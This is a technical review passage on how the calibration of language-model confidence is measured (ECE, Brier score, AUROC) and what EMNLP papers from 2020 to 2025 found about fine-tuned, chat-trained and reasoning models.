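# Calibration and expressed confidence of language models in EMNLP papers

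## What calibration means and how it is measured

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Since 2020, researchers have tested successive generations of models for calibration at EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), an annual conference organised by a special interest group of the Association for Computational Linguistics, according to Stony Brook University's *EMNLP 2026*.

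Confidence matters because it lets people withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a paper from outside EMNLP whose definitions the EMNLP papers use, gives the example of a program that diagnoses disease and should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Accuracy alone cannot support that decision. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that if two models are both right 90% of the time but only one gives its errors lower confidence, that one is far more useful.

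### Where the confidence comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. When the answer is a single label, such as "yes", researchers can use the probability the model assigns to that label. For a longer answer, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens. This makes long answers look doubtful merely because they are long, so researchers often correct for length. Desai and Durrett (2020) used label probabilities as confidences in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*.

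Many commercial chat models do not expose these numbers. A researcher can still get a sampled probability by asking the same question several times and counting how often each answer comes back. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) drew ten answers per question, took the most common one and used a second model to decide when two differently worded answers meant the same thing. Ten samples can only give confidences in steps of 0.1, and the method multiplies the computation needed for each question.

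Verbalized confidence is what the model states in its output, as a number ("80%") or a phrase ("highly likely"). It is the only one of these signals that ordinary chat model users see. It can differ from the token probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse.

Training affects calibration. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs in that text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, either for one task or for following instructions in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model towards answers that people prefer. Tian and colleagues explain that this last step could damage the calibration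 of token probabilities because its objective rewards concentrating probability on the preferred answer, whether or not that much probability is justified.

### Expected calibration error

Nobody can check the confidence of a single answer, because the answer is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore sort answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, in which larger groups count for more:

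$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here N is the number of answers, M is the number of groups, and n_m is the number of answers in group m. The terms acc_m and conf_m are that group's accuracy and average confidence. A lower value means better calibration.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy is 75% in the first group, a gap of 0.15, and 60% in the second, where there is no gap. The model is therefore overconfident only in the answers it gives at 0.9. ECE weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

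Some papers print ECE as a percentage and others as a fraction. Desai and Durrett, like Guo and colleagues, would print the example's value as 9, while Tian and colleagues would print it as 0.09. An ECE of 2 in one paper can therefore be a smaller error than 0.05 in another.

A weakness of ECE is that it depends on how answers are grouped. Suppose that 30 of the 40 answers at 0.6 had been right. The first group would be overconfident by 0.15 and the second underconfident by the same amount, so ECE would be 0.15. If all 100 answers were in one group, these errors would largely cancel. Average confidence would be 0.78 and accuracy 75%, so ECE would be only 0.03. Desai and Durrett used ten bins and Guo and colleagues fifteen, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify such choices.

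Small tests also bias ECE upward, because it counts chance gaps in either direction as errors. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gave 60 answers at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6 would have an ECE of about 0.04 on average. The example's 0.09 is above that, but a difference of 0.02 between two models on a test this small could easily be due to chance.

### Scoring single answers, and telling right from wrong

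The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It uses individual answers rather than groups. In the example, the squared difference at 0.9 confidence is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.6, it is 0.16 for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. The average over all 100 answers is 0.222, and again lower is better.

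This single number combines three parts, which *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on training models to judge their own reasoning, lists as calibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the example, 69% of the answers are right, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.69 would score 0.214, which is the uncertainty part. Miscalibration adds 0.0135. Resolution, the extent to which the groups differ in accuracy, subtracts 0.0054. The model's confidences therefore score slightly worse than a constant 0.69 would, even though they carry some information about which answers to trust.

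AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. The 69 right and 31 wrong answers in the example form 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs and the lower in 360, and the remaining 1,059 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore about 0.58, which is poor. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it cannot show whether answers given with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time.

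### Withholding doubtful answers

In selective answering, the model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and its coverage is the share of questions it answers. If the model in the example answers only when its confidence is 0.9, it answers 60% of the questions and gets 75% of those right, compared with 69% when it answers everything. Plotting accuracy against coverage for every possible threshold gives a curve. Tian and colleagues call the area under this curve "AUC", which is a different quantity from AUROC.

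The order of the confidence scores determines which answers go first, but a threshold gives the accuracy it implies only if the scores are calibrated. With these miscalibrated scores, an operator who set the threshold at 0.9 to get 90% accuracy would get 75%.

Withholding also discards correct answers. In the example, it removes 16 errors but also 24 right answers, more than a third of the model's right answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a position paper from outside EMNLP, estimate this loss under more realistic conditions. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its valid answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from 0.95 upwards. In their literature review, published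 results for factual question answering mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Good calibration alone does not keep withholding from discarding many valid answers, although the exact percentages depend on how they built the simulation.

### Temperature scaling, and why a low ECE is not enough

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each option. Temperature scaling divides all of these scores by one number, T. A T above 1 makes the confidences less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Researchers choose T on a separate set of questions with known answers, usually picking the value that makes those answers most probable. The highest-scoring option stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change.

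For a yes/no question this amounts to dividing the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, which is 0.75. A confidence of 0.6 becomes about 0.55. The first group of the example now matches its accuracy exactly, while the second, which was fine before, is slightly underconfident; one shared factor cannot suit both. ECE falls from 0.09 to about 0.02. AUROC stays at 0.58, because the order of the answers has not changed. (With more than two options, scaling can swap the order of two questions whose confidences were close, but the effect is usually small.)

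So the repair improves calibration without making errors any easier to find. Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be useless for finding errors. Tian and colleagues give the example of a system that guesses at random on yes/no questions and always states 50% confidence, which gives it an ECE of zero. A model that assigned 0.69 to every answer in the 100-answer example would also have an ECE of zero.

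| Confidences in the 100-answer example | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as given | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 and 0.55, after scaling with T = 2 | 0.02 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 for every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |

A real system behaved much like the last row. *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022), published in the Findings of EMNLP, the conference's companion volume, studied a program that looks up Wikipedia passages and extracts answers from them. On Natural Questions, the dataset the program was built for, temperature scaling cut ECE from 27.1% to 4.0% while accuracy stayed at 32.9%. On HotpotQA, a dataset the program had not trained on, scaling moved every confidence into the range from 0.1 to 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed throughout, so a user would have learned that the program was often wrong but little about which answers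 were wrong.

Si and colleagues proposed MacroCE as a replacement for ECE. It computes the average gap between confidence and 1 on correct answers and the average gap between confidence and 0 on wrong answers, then takes the mean of the two. On Natural Questions, temperature scaling lowered MacroCE only from 43.6% to 42.5%. MacroCE exposes the problem well, but it is an awkward replacement because its penalty is linear. The best score therefore always comes from a confidence of exactly 0 or 1, even on a question where the appropriate confidence is 0.6. Reporting ECE and AUROC together measures the two properties separately, without penalizing an appropriate confidence of 0.6.

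### Comparing one model with another

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they allow that they may have missed isolated cases. Outside researchers therefore have to measure calibration themselves to compare models, and ECE's dependence on accuracy also complicates their rankings.

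A model can look better calibrated than another just because it is more accurate. If two models give every answer a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.3 and 0.1, but neither model's confidence helps identify its wrong answers. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) found this pattern in practice. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of models, the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE had a correlation of −0.67, so models with a larger lead in accuracy tended to have a larger apparent lead in calibration.

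They then compared the models again with accuracy held equal, in three ways. The first keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second keeps every question but gives the stronger model's errors more weight, until its accuracy matches the weaker model's. In the third, both models judge the same pool of candidate answers. They compared small models with large ones, and models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The ranking by ordinary ECE stayed the same under all three methods in only 28.3% of 120 cases. All the models were open, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to the leading commercial systems.

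Ordinary ECE correctly ranks the model that is right 80% of the time in the example above as better calibrated, because its confidence of 0.9 is closer to its accuracy. Reweighting can also make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated. A model that gives 0.9 to every answer and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but reweighting its answers to match a weaker model's 50% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.4. Someone who relies on one model for one kind of question needs the ordinary ECE, because it reflects how often the model is actually wrong. Accuracy-controlled scores help test whether a larger or newer model has become better at judging its own answers, which a lower ECE alone does not establish.

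## 2020: probabilities of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa

Before 2020, researchers usually expected larger neural networks to be overconfident, because Guo and colleagues had found in 2017 that deeper or wider image classifiers made fewer errors but had higher ECE. Training rewards a network for putting probability on the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its training score only by becoming more confident about them. That confidence carries over to new examples, where it is less often justified. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's calibration worsened.

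In language processing, researchers mostly judged a system by its single best output. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015) argued for testing a system's probabilities directly in their EMNLP paper, *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*. They trained two simple classifiers to guess whether a tweet had originally contained a smiley. Naive Bayes, which treats every word as independent evidence, made slightly better predictions than logistic regression but was worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.105 against 0.041 for logistic regression. These errors are root-mean-square measures, so they are not comparable with ECE.

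### Pretrained models against older ones

Desai and Durrett tested BERT and RoBERTa, which each have about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both models were pretrained on large bodies of text by filling in missing words, RoBERTa on about ten times as much text as BERT. Researchers then add a small classifying layer and fine-tune the model on labelled examples, so that it gives each possible label a probability rather than writing an answer. Desai and Durrett compared them with two older models that had no such pretraining, Decomposable Attention (DA), with 382,000 parameters, and ESIM, with 4 million. Because these are much smaller, BERT and RoBERTa should have been the most overconfident of the four if size caused overconfidence.

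There were three tasks, each with a test set from the same dataset as the training examples (familiar data) and another from a different dataset (unfamiliar data):

- Natural language inference: does one sentence imply another, contradict it, or neither? The models trained on SNLI, which consists of image captions. The unfamiliar set, MNLI, covers several genres of speech and writing.
- Paraphrase detection: do two texts mean the same? The models trained on QQP, pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the unfamiliar set was TwitterPPDB, pairs of tweets.
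- Commonsense reasoning: which of four continuations of a sentence is most plausible? The models trained on SWAG. The unfamiliar set, HellaSWAG, has wrong options designed to fool pretrained models.

Desai and Durrett fine-tuned each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Model | SNLI (familiar) | QQP (familiar) | SWAG (familiar) | MNLI (unfamiliar) | TwitterPPDB (unfamiliar) | HellaSWAG (unfamiliar) |
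|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1.02 | 3.37 | 5.98 | 8.79 | 9.79 | 40.37 |
| ESIM | 1.33 | 3.65 | 7.01 | 12.78 | 8.38 | 19.57 |
| BERT | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.49 | 7.03 | 8.51 | 12.62 |
| RoBERTa | 1.93 | 2.33 | 1.76 | 3.62 | 9.55 | 11.93 |

The two older models fit the 2017 pattern on familiar data, since ESIM is larger and more accurate than DA and has higher ECE on all three tasks. BERT and RoBERTa do not fit it. They are more than 25 times the size of ESIM, yet their ECE on familiar data stays below 3%, although both older models have lower ECE on SNLI. The paper's best-known claim, that pretraining can make calibration error on unfamiliar data up to 3.5 times lower, comes from the MNLI results, where ECE is 3.62% for RoBERTa and 12.78% for ESIM.

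RoBERTa may have had a lower ECE than ESIM only because it was much more accurate, not because it was more cautious. RoBERTa got 79% of the MNLI questions right and ESIM 61%. If both were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence was about 82% and 74%, which would make RoBERTa the more confident of the two. The result also does not establish that RoBERTa gave its wrong answers lower confidence, and Desai and Durrett did not report AUROC or a similar measure.

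TwitterPPDB is an exception to the claim. ESIM's ECE there is lower than RoBERTa's and practically equal to BERT's. A later result suggests that the dataset is part of the problem. In *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, Dan and Roth (2021) trained BERT on TwitterPPDB, and its in-domain ECE was still 5.73%. In TwitterPPDB, two tweets are labeled as paraphrases if they share a link, which probably mislabels some pairs.

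The HellaSWAG figures also need care. Desai and Durrett split the available questions into two halves of 5,021, one for tuning and one for testing. RoBERTa answered 42% of the test half correctly, with an ECE of 11.9%, and 59% of the tuning half, with an ECE of 5.7%. The gap is too large to plausibly be chance, so the halves must differ systematically. A model's calibration on unfamiliar data therefore depends heavily on which data is chosen.

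### Two remedies and their trade-off

Desai and Durrett then used temperature scaling to reduce the calibration errors. With the temperature T fitted on in-domain data, RoBERTa's ECE fell to between 0.76% and 0.88% on the three in-domain test sets. The method barely helped on HellaSWAG, where the best T was 2.77, compared with 1.10 for SWAG. Finding the HellaSWAG value requires labelled examples from that dataset.

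The other remedy, label smoothing, changes the target probabilities used in training. Normally, if the first of three labels is correct, the targets are 1, 0 and 0. With label smoothing they become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so training no longer pushes the model's confidence towards 1. The table shows both remedies for RoBERTa, again as ECE in percent.

| Test set | Ordinary training | With temperature scaling | With label smoothing instead |
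|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 |
| QQP (familiar) | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 |
| MNLI (unfamiliar) | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
| TwitterPPDB (unfamiliar) | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| HellaSWAG (unfamiliar) | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 |

Label smoothing lowers confidence on all questions, familiar or not, which helps where the model was badly overconfident and hurts where it was not, as on familiar data. If a model should give a label probability p but fits the smoothed targets exactly, it will give 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) instead. RoBERTa is right on about 91% of SNLI questions, and for p = 0.91 the formula gives about 0.82. The model would then be underconfident by 9 points, somewhat more than the measured 6.38.

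Desai and Durrett conclude that label smoothing is generally more effective than temperature scaling on unfamiliar data, but their results support a narrower claim. Across two models and three unfamiliar test sets, smoothing alone beat temperature scaling alone in three of six comparisons. It won by a wide margin for both models on HellaSWAG and lost for both on MNLI.

So the right remedy depends on how far the data in use differ from the training data, which an operator often does not know in advance. It is probably safest to label a sample of the data in use, measure ECE on it and fit T to it. A developer's ECE figure from familiar data is likely to be too optimistic. Researchers still test on both matched and shifted data, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a paper from outside EMNLP, describes the matched condition as "the best-case scenario".

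The trade-off may also be avoidable. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Findings of EMNLP 2022), Xiao, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with five training objectives. One of them, focal loss, gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies correctly and confidently, so training does less to raise its confidence further. Models trained with it had competitively low ECE on familiar and unfamiliar data in all three tasks.

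### Model size

BERT and RoBERTa are about the same size, so Desai and Durrett could not test whether size matters among pretrained models. Dan and Roth tested this in the Findings of EMNLP 2021 with five versions of BERT, ranging from 4 million to 110 million parameters.

Smaller models seem to be no worse calibrated than larger ones on familiar data. The smallest version had a lower ECE than the largest on four of six datasets. On movie reviews, its ECE was 4.49% against 8.07% for the largest, though it was also less accurate (80% against 91%). Versions in the middle often did worse than both the smallest and the largest, and two of the test sets had fewer than 1,000 examples.

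The larger models were better calibrated on unfamiliar data. After training on SNLI, the smallest version had an ECE of 19.64% on MNLI and the largest 7.25%. Dan and Roth also trained the same models on MNLI itself, which separates the effect of unfamiliarity from the difficulty of MNLI. The smallest version then had an ECE of 3.61% on MNLI and the largest 4.72%, so unfamiliarity had added about 16 points to the small model's ECE and less than 3 to the large one's. Label smoothing removed the large model's advantage. With it, the models trained on SNLI had ECEs of 3.65% (smallest) and 4.98% (largest) on MNLI.

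Xiao and colleagues checked the result on five families of pretrained models, comparing a version of each with 110 to 140 million parameters to one with about 340 million. The larger versions were again better calibrated on unfamiliar data and slightly worse on familiar data, except in commonsense reasoning, where they were clearly better on familiar data too. The older belief also weakened in image classification, where it began. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), a study from outside EMNLP, found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, and that neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained why. The overconfidence reported in 2017 seems to have come more from how people built and trained networks at that time than from size in general.

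### Confidence from inside newer models

By EMNLP 2025, researchers were studying models with billions of parameters that write their own answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which is not an EMNLP paper, gives a theoretical reason to expect reasonable token probabilities from such models after pretraining. It argues that training to predict the next token should produce calibration on data like the training data, if the model's internal state already reflects how its probability will be spread over possible answers. The argument does not extend to models after RLHF.

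Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, studied where in a model this calibration arises. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and normally only the last one feeds the step that produces token probabilities. Joshi and colleagues applied that step after every layer and measured accuracy and ECE on multiple-choice exam questions. In Phi-2, a small open model, accuracy stayed near chance until about layer 22 and levelled off by layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell over the last three layers, while accuracy hardly changed. Three other open models showed a similar pattern. Part of the mid-layer calibration error could come from the method, because the final step is designed for the last layer's output. Even so, the probabilities are unreliable when answers are taken from an earlier layer to save computation.

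They also averaged the direction in which Phi-2's internal state moved over those last three layers. Moving the state slightly further in that direction lowered ECE without reducing accuracy, including on questions from other subjects. The same direction did not work in Mistral or Llama 2.

A second EMNLP 2025 paper uses the internal state to build a new confidence score. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, start from the idea that a correct answer should be harder to dislodge than a wrong one. Their method, CCPS, works on each token of an answer that the model has already given:

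1. It takes the final hidden state H₀, the list of several thousand numbers from which the model computed the token's probability.
2. It finds the direction d in which a small change to H₀ would reduce that probability fastest.
3. It pushes the state along d in five steps and recomputes the token probabilities after each one:

$$H_s = H_0 + \epsilon_s d, \qquad \epsilon_s = 4, 8, 12, 16, 20$$

4. It records 75 measurements, such as how spread out the probabilities were at the start, how far ahead the top token remains after a push, and how large a push it takes for another token to come first.
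5. A small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, turns these measurements into a probability that the answer is correct.

CCPS leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate classifier, which has fewer than 10,000 parameters for multiple-choice questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained this classifier on a mix of public question sets and tested it on two others, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, so the test questions were at least partly unfamiliar. Across four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, CCPS cut ECE by about 55% on average compared with the strongest earlier method.

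The cuts in that average range from 9% to 88%. Some of the largest are on Qwen2.5-32B, where the earlier methods failed badly. On MMLU, the better of the two main competitors had an ECE of 43% with this model. Without Qwen2.5-32B, the average cut would still be large, at about 46%.

The gains are smaller when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one. On written answers, CCPS had an ECE between 6.7% and 8.7%, but its AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.71, and for two of the four models an earlier method was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With an AUROC in that range, withholding doubtful answers still discards many right ones, as in the simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias. CCPS also needs access to the model's hidden states, so people who use a commercial chat model over the internet can't use it.

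## 2023: asking chat models for their confidence, and later tests of the result

By 2023 most people who used language models used chat assistants, which developers had trained with RLHF. This made confidence scores harder to get, because the training seemed to damage the calibration of a model's answer probabilities and many developers hid those probabilities. At EMNLP 2023, Tian and colleagues tested whether simply asking the model how confident it is could get around both problems.

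### What chat training does to answer probabilities

Llama 2 is an open model, so Tian and colleagues could compare its 70-billion-parameter version before and after chat training. The chat version's answer probabilities were generally worse calibrated. OpenAI had reported the same effect in GPT-4. Llama 2's chat training included both RLHF and ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

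Newer open models have the same problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a preprint from outside EMNLP, tested five families of models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining). ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B. Wrong answers given with high confidence became 10 to 35 times as common. In Qwen3-14B, they rose from about 0.5% to about 9% of all questions.

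Not every test has come out this way. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), in the Findings of EMNLP, followed calibration through pretraining and alignment training (training a model to follow instructions and people's preferences), and later researchers cite it as evidence that alignment does harm. Oh and Hwang (2024) questioned that conclusion in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, which they presented at EMNLP 2024. They compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, and varied how they measured calibration:

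- They read the model's confidence in an option from all the tokens of its text, from its least likely token only, or from the option's letter (A, B, C or D).
- They scored the result with ECE, which checks only the option the model chose, or with static calibration error (SCE), which also checks the probabilities of the other options.

With ECE, tuning sometimes improved calibration, for example in Llama-3-8B on humanities questions. When Oh and Hwang used SCE with all the tokens, those improvements disappeared or reversed. Some returned when they used the least likely token, and Mistral-7B's error fell by about 6% on two of the tasks. The result was the same for every model and task only when they combined SCE with option letters, and in that case tuning increased the error.

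Oh and Hwang call this the stricter analysis and conclude that alignment harms calibration. Their preference for letters is reasonable, because the options in a question often share most of their text ("2.2x10^11 kg" and "2.2x10^14 kg"), which makes differences in their probabilities less clear. Still, the result is uniform for only one of several combinations. On every task, OLMo-7B had the largest relative increase in calibration error and Qwen2-72B the smallest, which Oh and Hwang attribute mainly to differences in the developers' training data and methods. A relative increase can also be large because the initial error was very small.

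### Counting answers or asking for a number

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on questions with short factual answers. The models were gpt-3.5-turbo (then the model behind ChatGPT), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The questions were 1,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a set that targets common misconceptions. The researchers used a GPT model to check whether each answer matched the reference answer.

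They got a confidence for each answer in several ways:

- Sampling: estimate a sampled probability from ten answers.
- One stated guess: ask for the best guess and the probability that it is correct, in a single reply.
- Several stated guesses: ask for two or four guesses with a probability each, and keep the guess with the highest.
- A phrase: let the model choose from a list that runs from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". A survey of 123 people supplied the probability that each phrase stands for. In a second version, the probability was the share of right answers that the model had achieved with that phrase on other questions.

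Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with probabilities estimated by sampling. They did not read token probabilities from the closed models, which matters for the later retest. The table gives ECE for gpt-3.5-turbo.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One stated guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Two stated guesses | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
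| Four stated guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, fitted values | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

On TriviaQA, asking for a number halves the ECE, and listing alternatives adds little. On SciQ, asking for a number lowers ECE by only 0.022, while asking for four guesses instead of one lowers it by a further 0.169, nearly 90% of the total gain. About three quarters of the gain on TruthfulQA also comes from the alternatives. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for alternatives from psychology, where experiments had found that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong. Listing alternatives may also help for a simpler reason. The probabilities of competing answers should add up to no more than 1, so a model that has to assign some to three other guesses has less left for its top guess.

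The better calibration did not make errors much easier to find. On SciQ, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve was 0.752 with sampling, 0.744 with one stated guess and 0.763 with four. The model mostly became less confident overall, which is also what temperature scaling does. Scaling the single stated guess reduced its ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084, close to the ECE of four guesses without scaling.

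Scaling helped the sampled probabilities less, and their ECE on SciQ was still 0.180 afterwards. This is partly a weakness of counting. When all ten samples agree, the sampled probability is exactly 1, and no temperature can lower it. A model that gives an answer with probability 0.97 will produce ten identical samples about three times in four. Scaling could reduce a token probability of 0.97, so the comparison after scaling is somewhat unfair to answer probabilities. (Doubling the number of samples for gpt-3.5-turbo made no meaningful difference to calibration.)

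### Where asking did not help

Across the five models and three question sets, asking for one guess with a stated confidence gave a lower ECE than sampling in 12 of 15 comparisons. Asking for four guesses did so in 14 and at least halved the ECE in eight. The result is strong, though not uniform, for models that had no special training in stating probabilities.

Claude 1 got worse on SciQ when it stated a single guess, with ECE rising from 0.216 to 0.265, and marginally worse on TruthfulQA. Claude 2 also got worse on SciQ, from 0.181 to 0.204, although four guesses then brought it down to 0.048. Llama-2-70B-Chat is a different kind of exception. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.151 to 0.071, but the area under its accuracy-coverage curve fell too, from 0.865 to 0.793. Its stated numbers were closer to its accuracy on average and apparently worse at putting right answers ahead of wrong ones.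 (The area also depends on how many answers are right, so it is not a pure measure of ranking.)

Small changes to the prompt also affected calibration. When gpt-3.5-turbo gave its guess first and its probability in a second reply, its ECE on SciQ was 0.340, clearly worse than with sampling. Tian and colleagues listed this sensitivity to the prompt as an open problem. All these results are for models from 2023, and developers have since released several newer generations.

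### The same answers under a different prompt

People often take the 2023 result to mean that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), a study from outside EMNLP, tested how much that comparison depends on how researchers read the token probability.

Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the three datasets from 2023 and on MMLU, a set of exam questions, which made 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model answered with Tian and colleagues' one-guess prompt. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the judgement of whether the answer was right fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they computed its token probability. That text was the bare question in one condition and the confidence prompt that had produced the answer in another.

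| | Bare question | Confidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ECE of token probability | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

The average ECE of the token probabilities was nearly the same with both prompts because changes in individual combinations cancelled out. The probabilities were below accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the confidence prompt. The confidence prompt therefore tended to improve calibration where the model was usually right, and never did where it was right less than half the time. Kim and Kang measured the gap in ECE between stated confidence and token probability. The gap's average size was 0.304 with the bare question, and changing the prompt shifted it by 0.287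 on average. In 8 of the 20 combinations, this reversed which of the two was better calibrated.

The confidence prompt raised the AUROC of token probability in every combination, and the average rose from clearly below that of stated confidence to somewhat above it. Raising all the probabilities without changing their order would have left AUROC unchanged.

Most of the shift came from the instruction to reply with only a short guess, rather than from the request for a probability. This is probably because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence. The probability of starting with "Paris" is then low whether or not Paris is right, so it partly measures style. When Kim and Kang started from a prompt that asked only for a short guess, moving to the full confidence prompt changed the ECE gap by 0.113 instead of 0.287, with no clear reversals. The effect was also small for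 four of the five models when they only had to pick an option letter. The overall shift was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

This does not overturn the 2023 measurements, as Kim and Kang acknowledge. Tian and colleagues counted answers that the model itself had produced, and their sampling prompt asked only for the guess, so their setup resembles the condition in which Kim and Kang found the smaller shift. Kim and Kang also acknowledge that the sampled baseline leaves no original token probability to copy. They tested no closed models and only the one-guess prompt, while the largest gains in 2023 came from asking for four guesses.

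However, stated confidence does not always beat token probability. In these newer but much smaller models, token probability had the lower average ECE under both prompts. Which signal does better depends on the model, the prompt and the measure, so a ranking that omits the prompt is not very informative.

Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate, and the stated numbers were crude. The models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. Switching a correct TriviaQA answer from one accepted form to another changed the confidence by 0.114, about twice as much. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint that covers 30 models and 10 tasks, found only weak agreement between stated and internal confidence on individual answers. A stated number is therefore a poor substitute for a token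 probability when the developer hides it.

### Models that reason before they answer

Tian and colleagues left open whether their findings would hold for reasoning and arithmetic. When they asked gpt-3.5-turbo to think step by step before answering, its calibration did not noticeably improve. Developers have since trained reasoning models, often through reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

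*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) compared models that share a base but differ in later training. One was the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-32B. A second was trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, and a third, Skywork-32B, added reinforcement learning to that training. On competition mathematics, the expected calibration error of stated confidence was 0.752 for the chat model, 0.240 for the second model and 0.183 for Skywork-32B.

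Much of the first drop in ECE came from better mathematics, with accuracy rising from 10% to 66%. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence was about 85% and 90%, so confidence rose while ECE fell. The improvement from reinforcement learning looks more like better self-assessment. Skywork-32B was less accurate, at 51%, but its average confidence fell to about 70% under the same assumption, and its AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.928.

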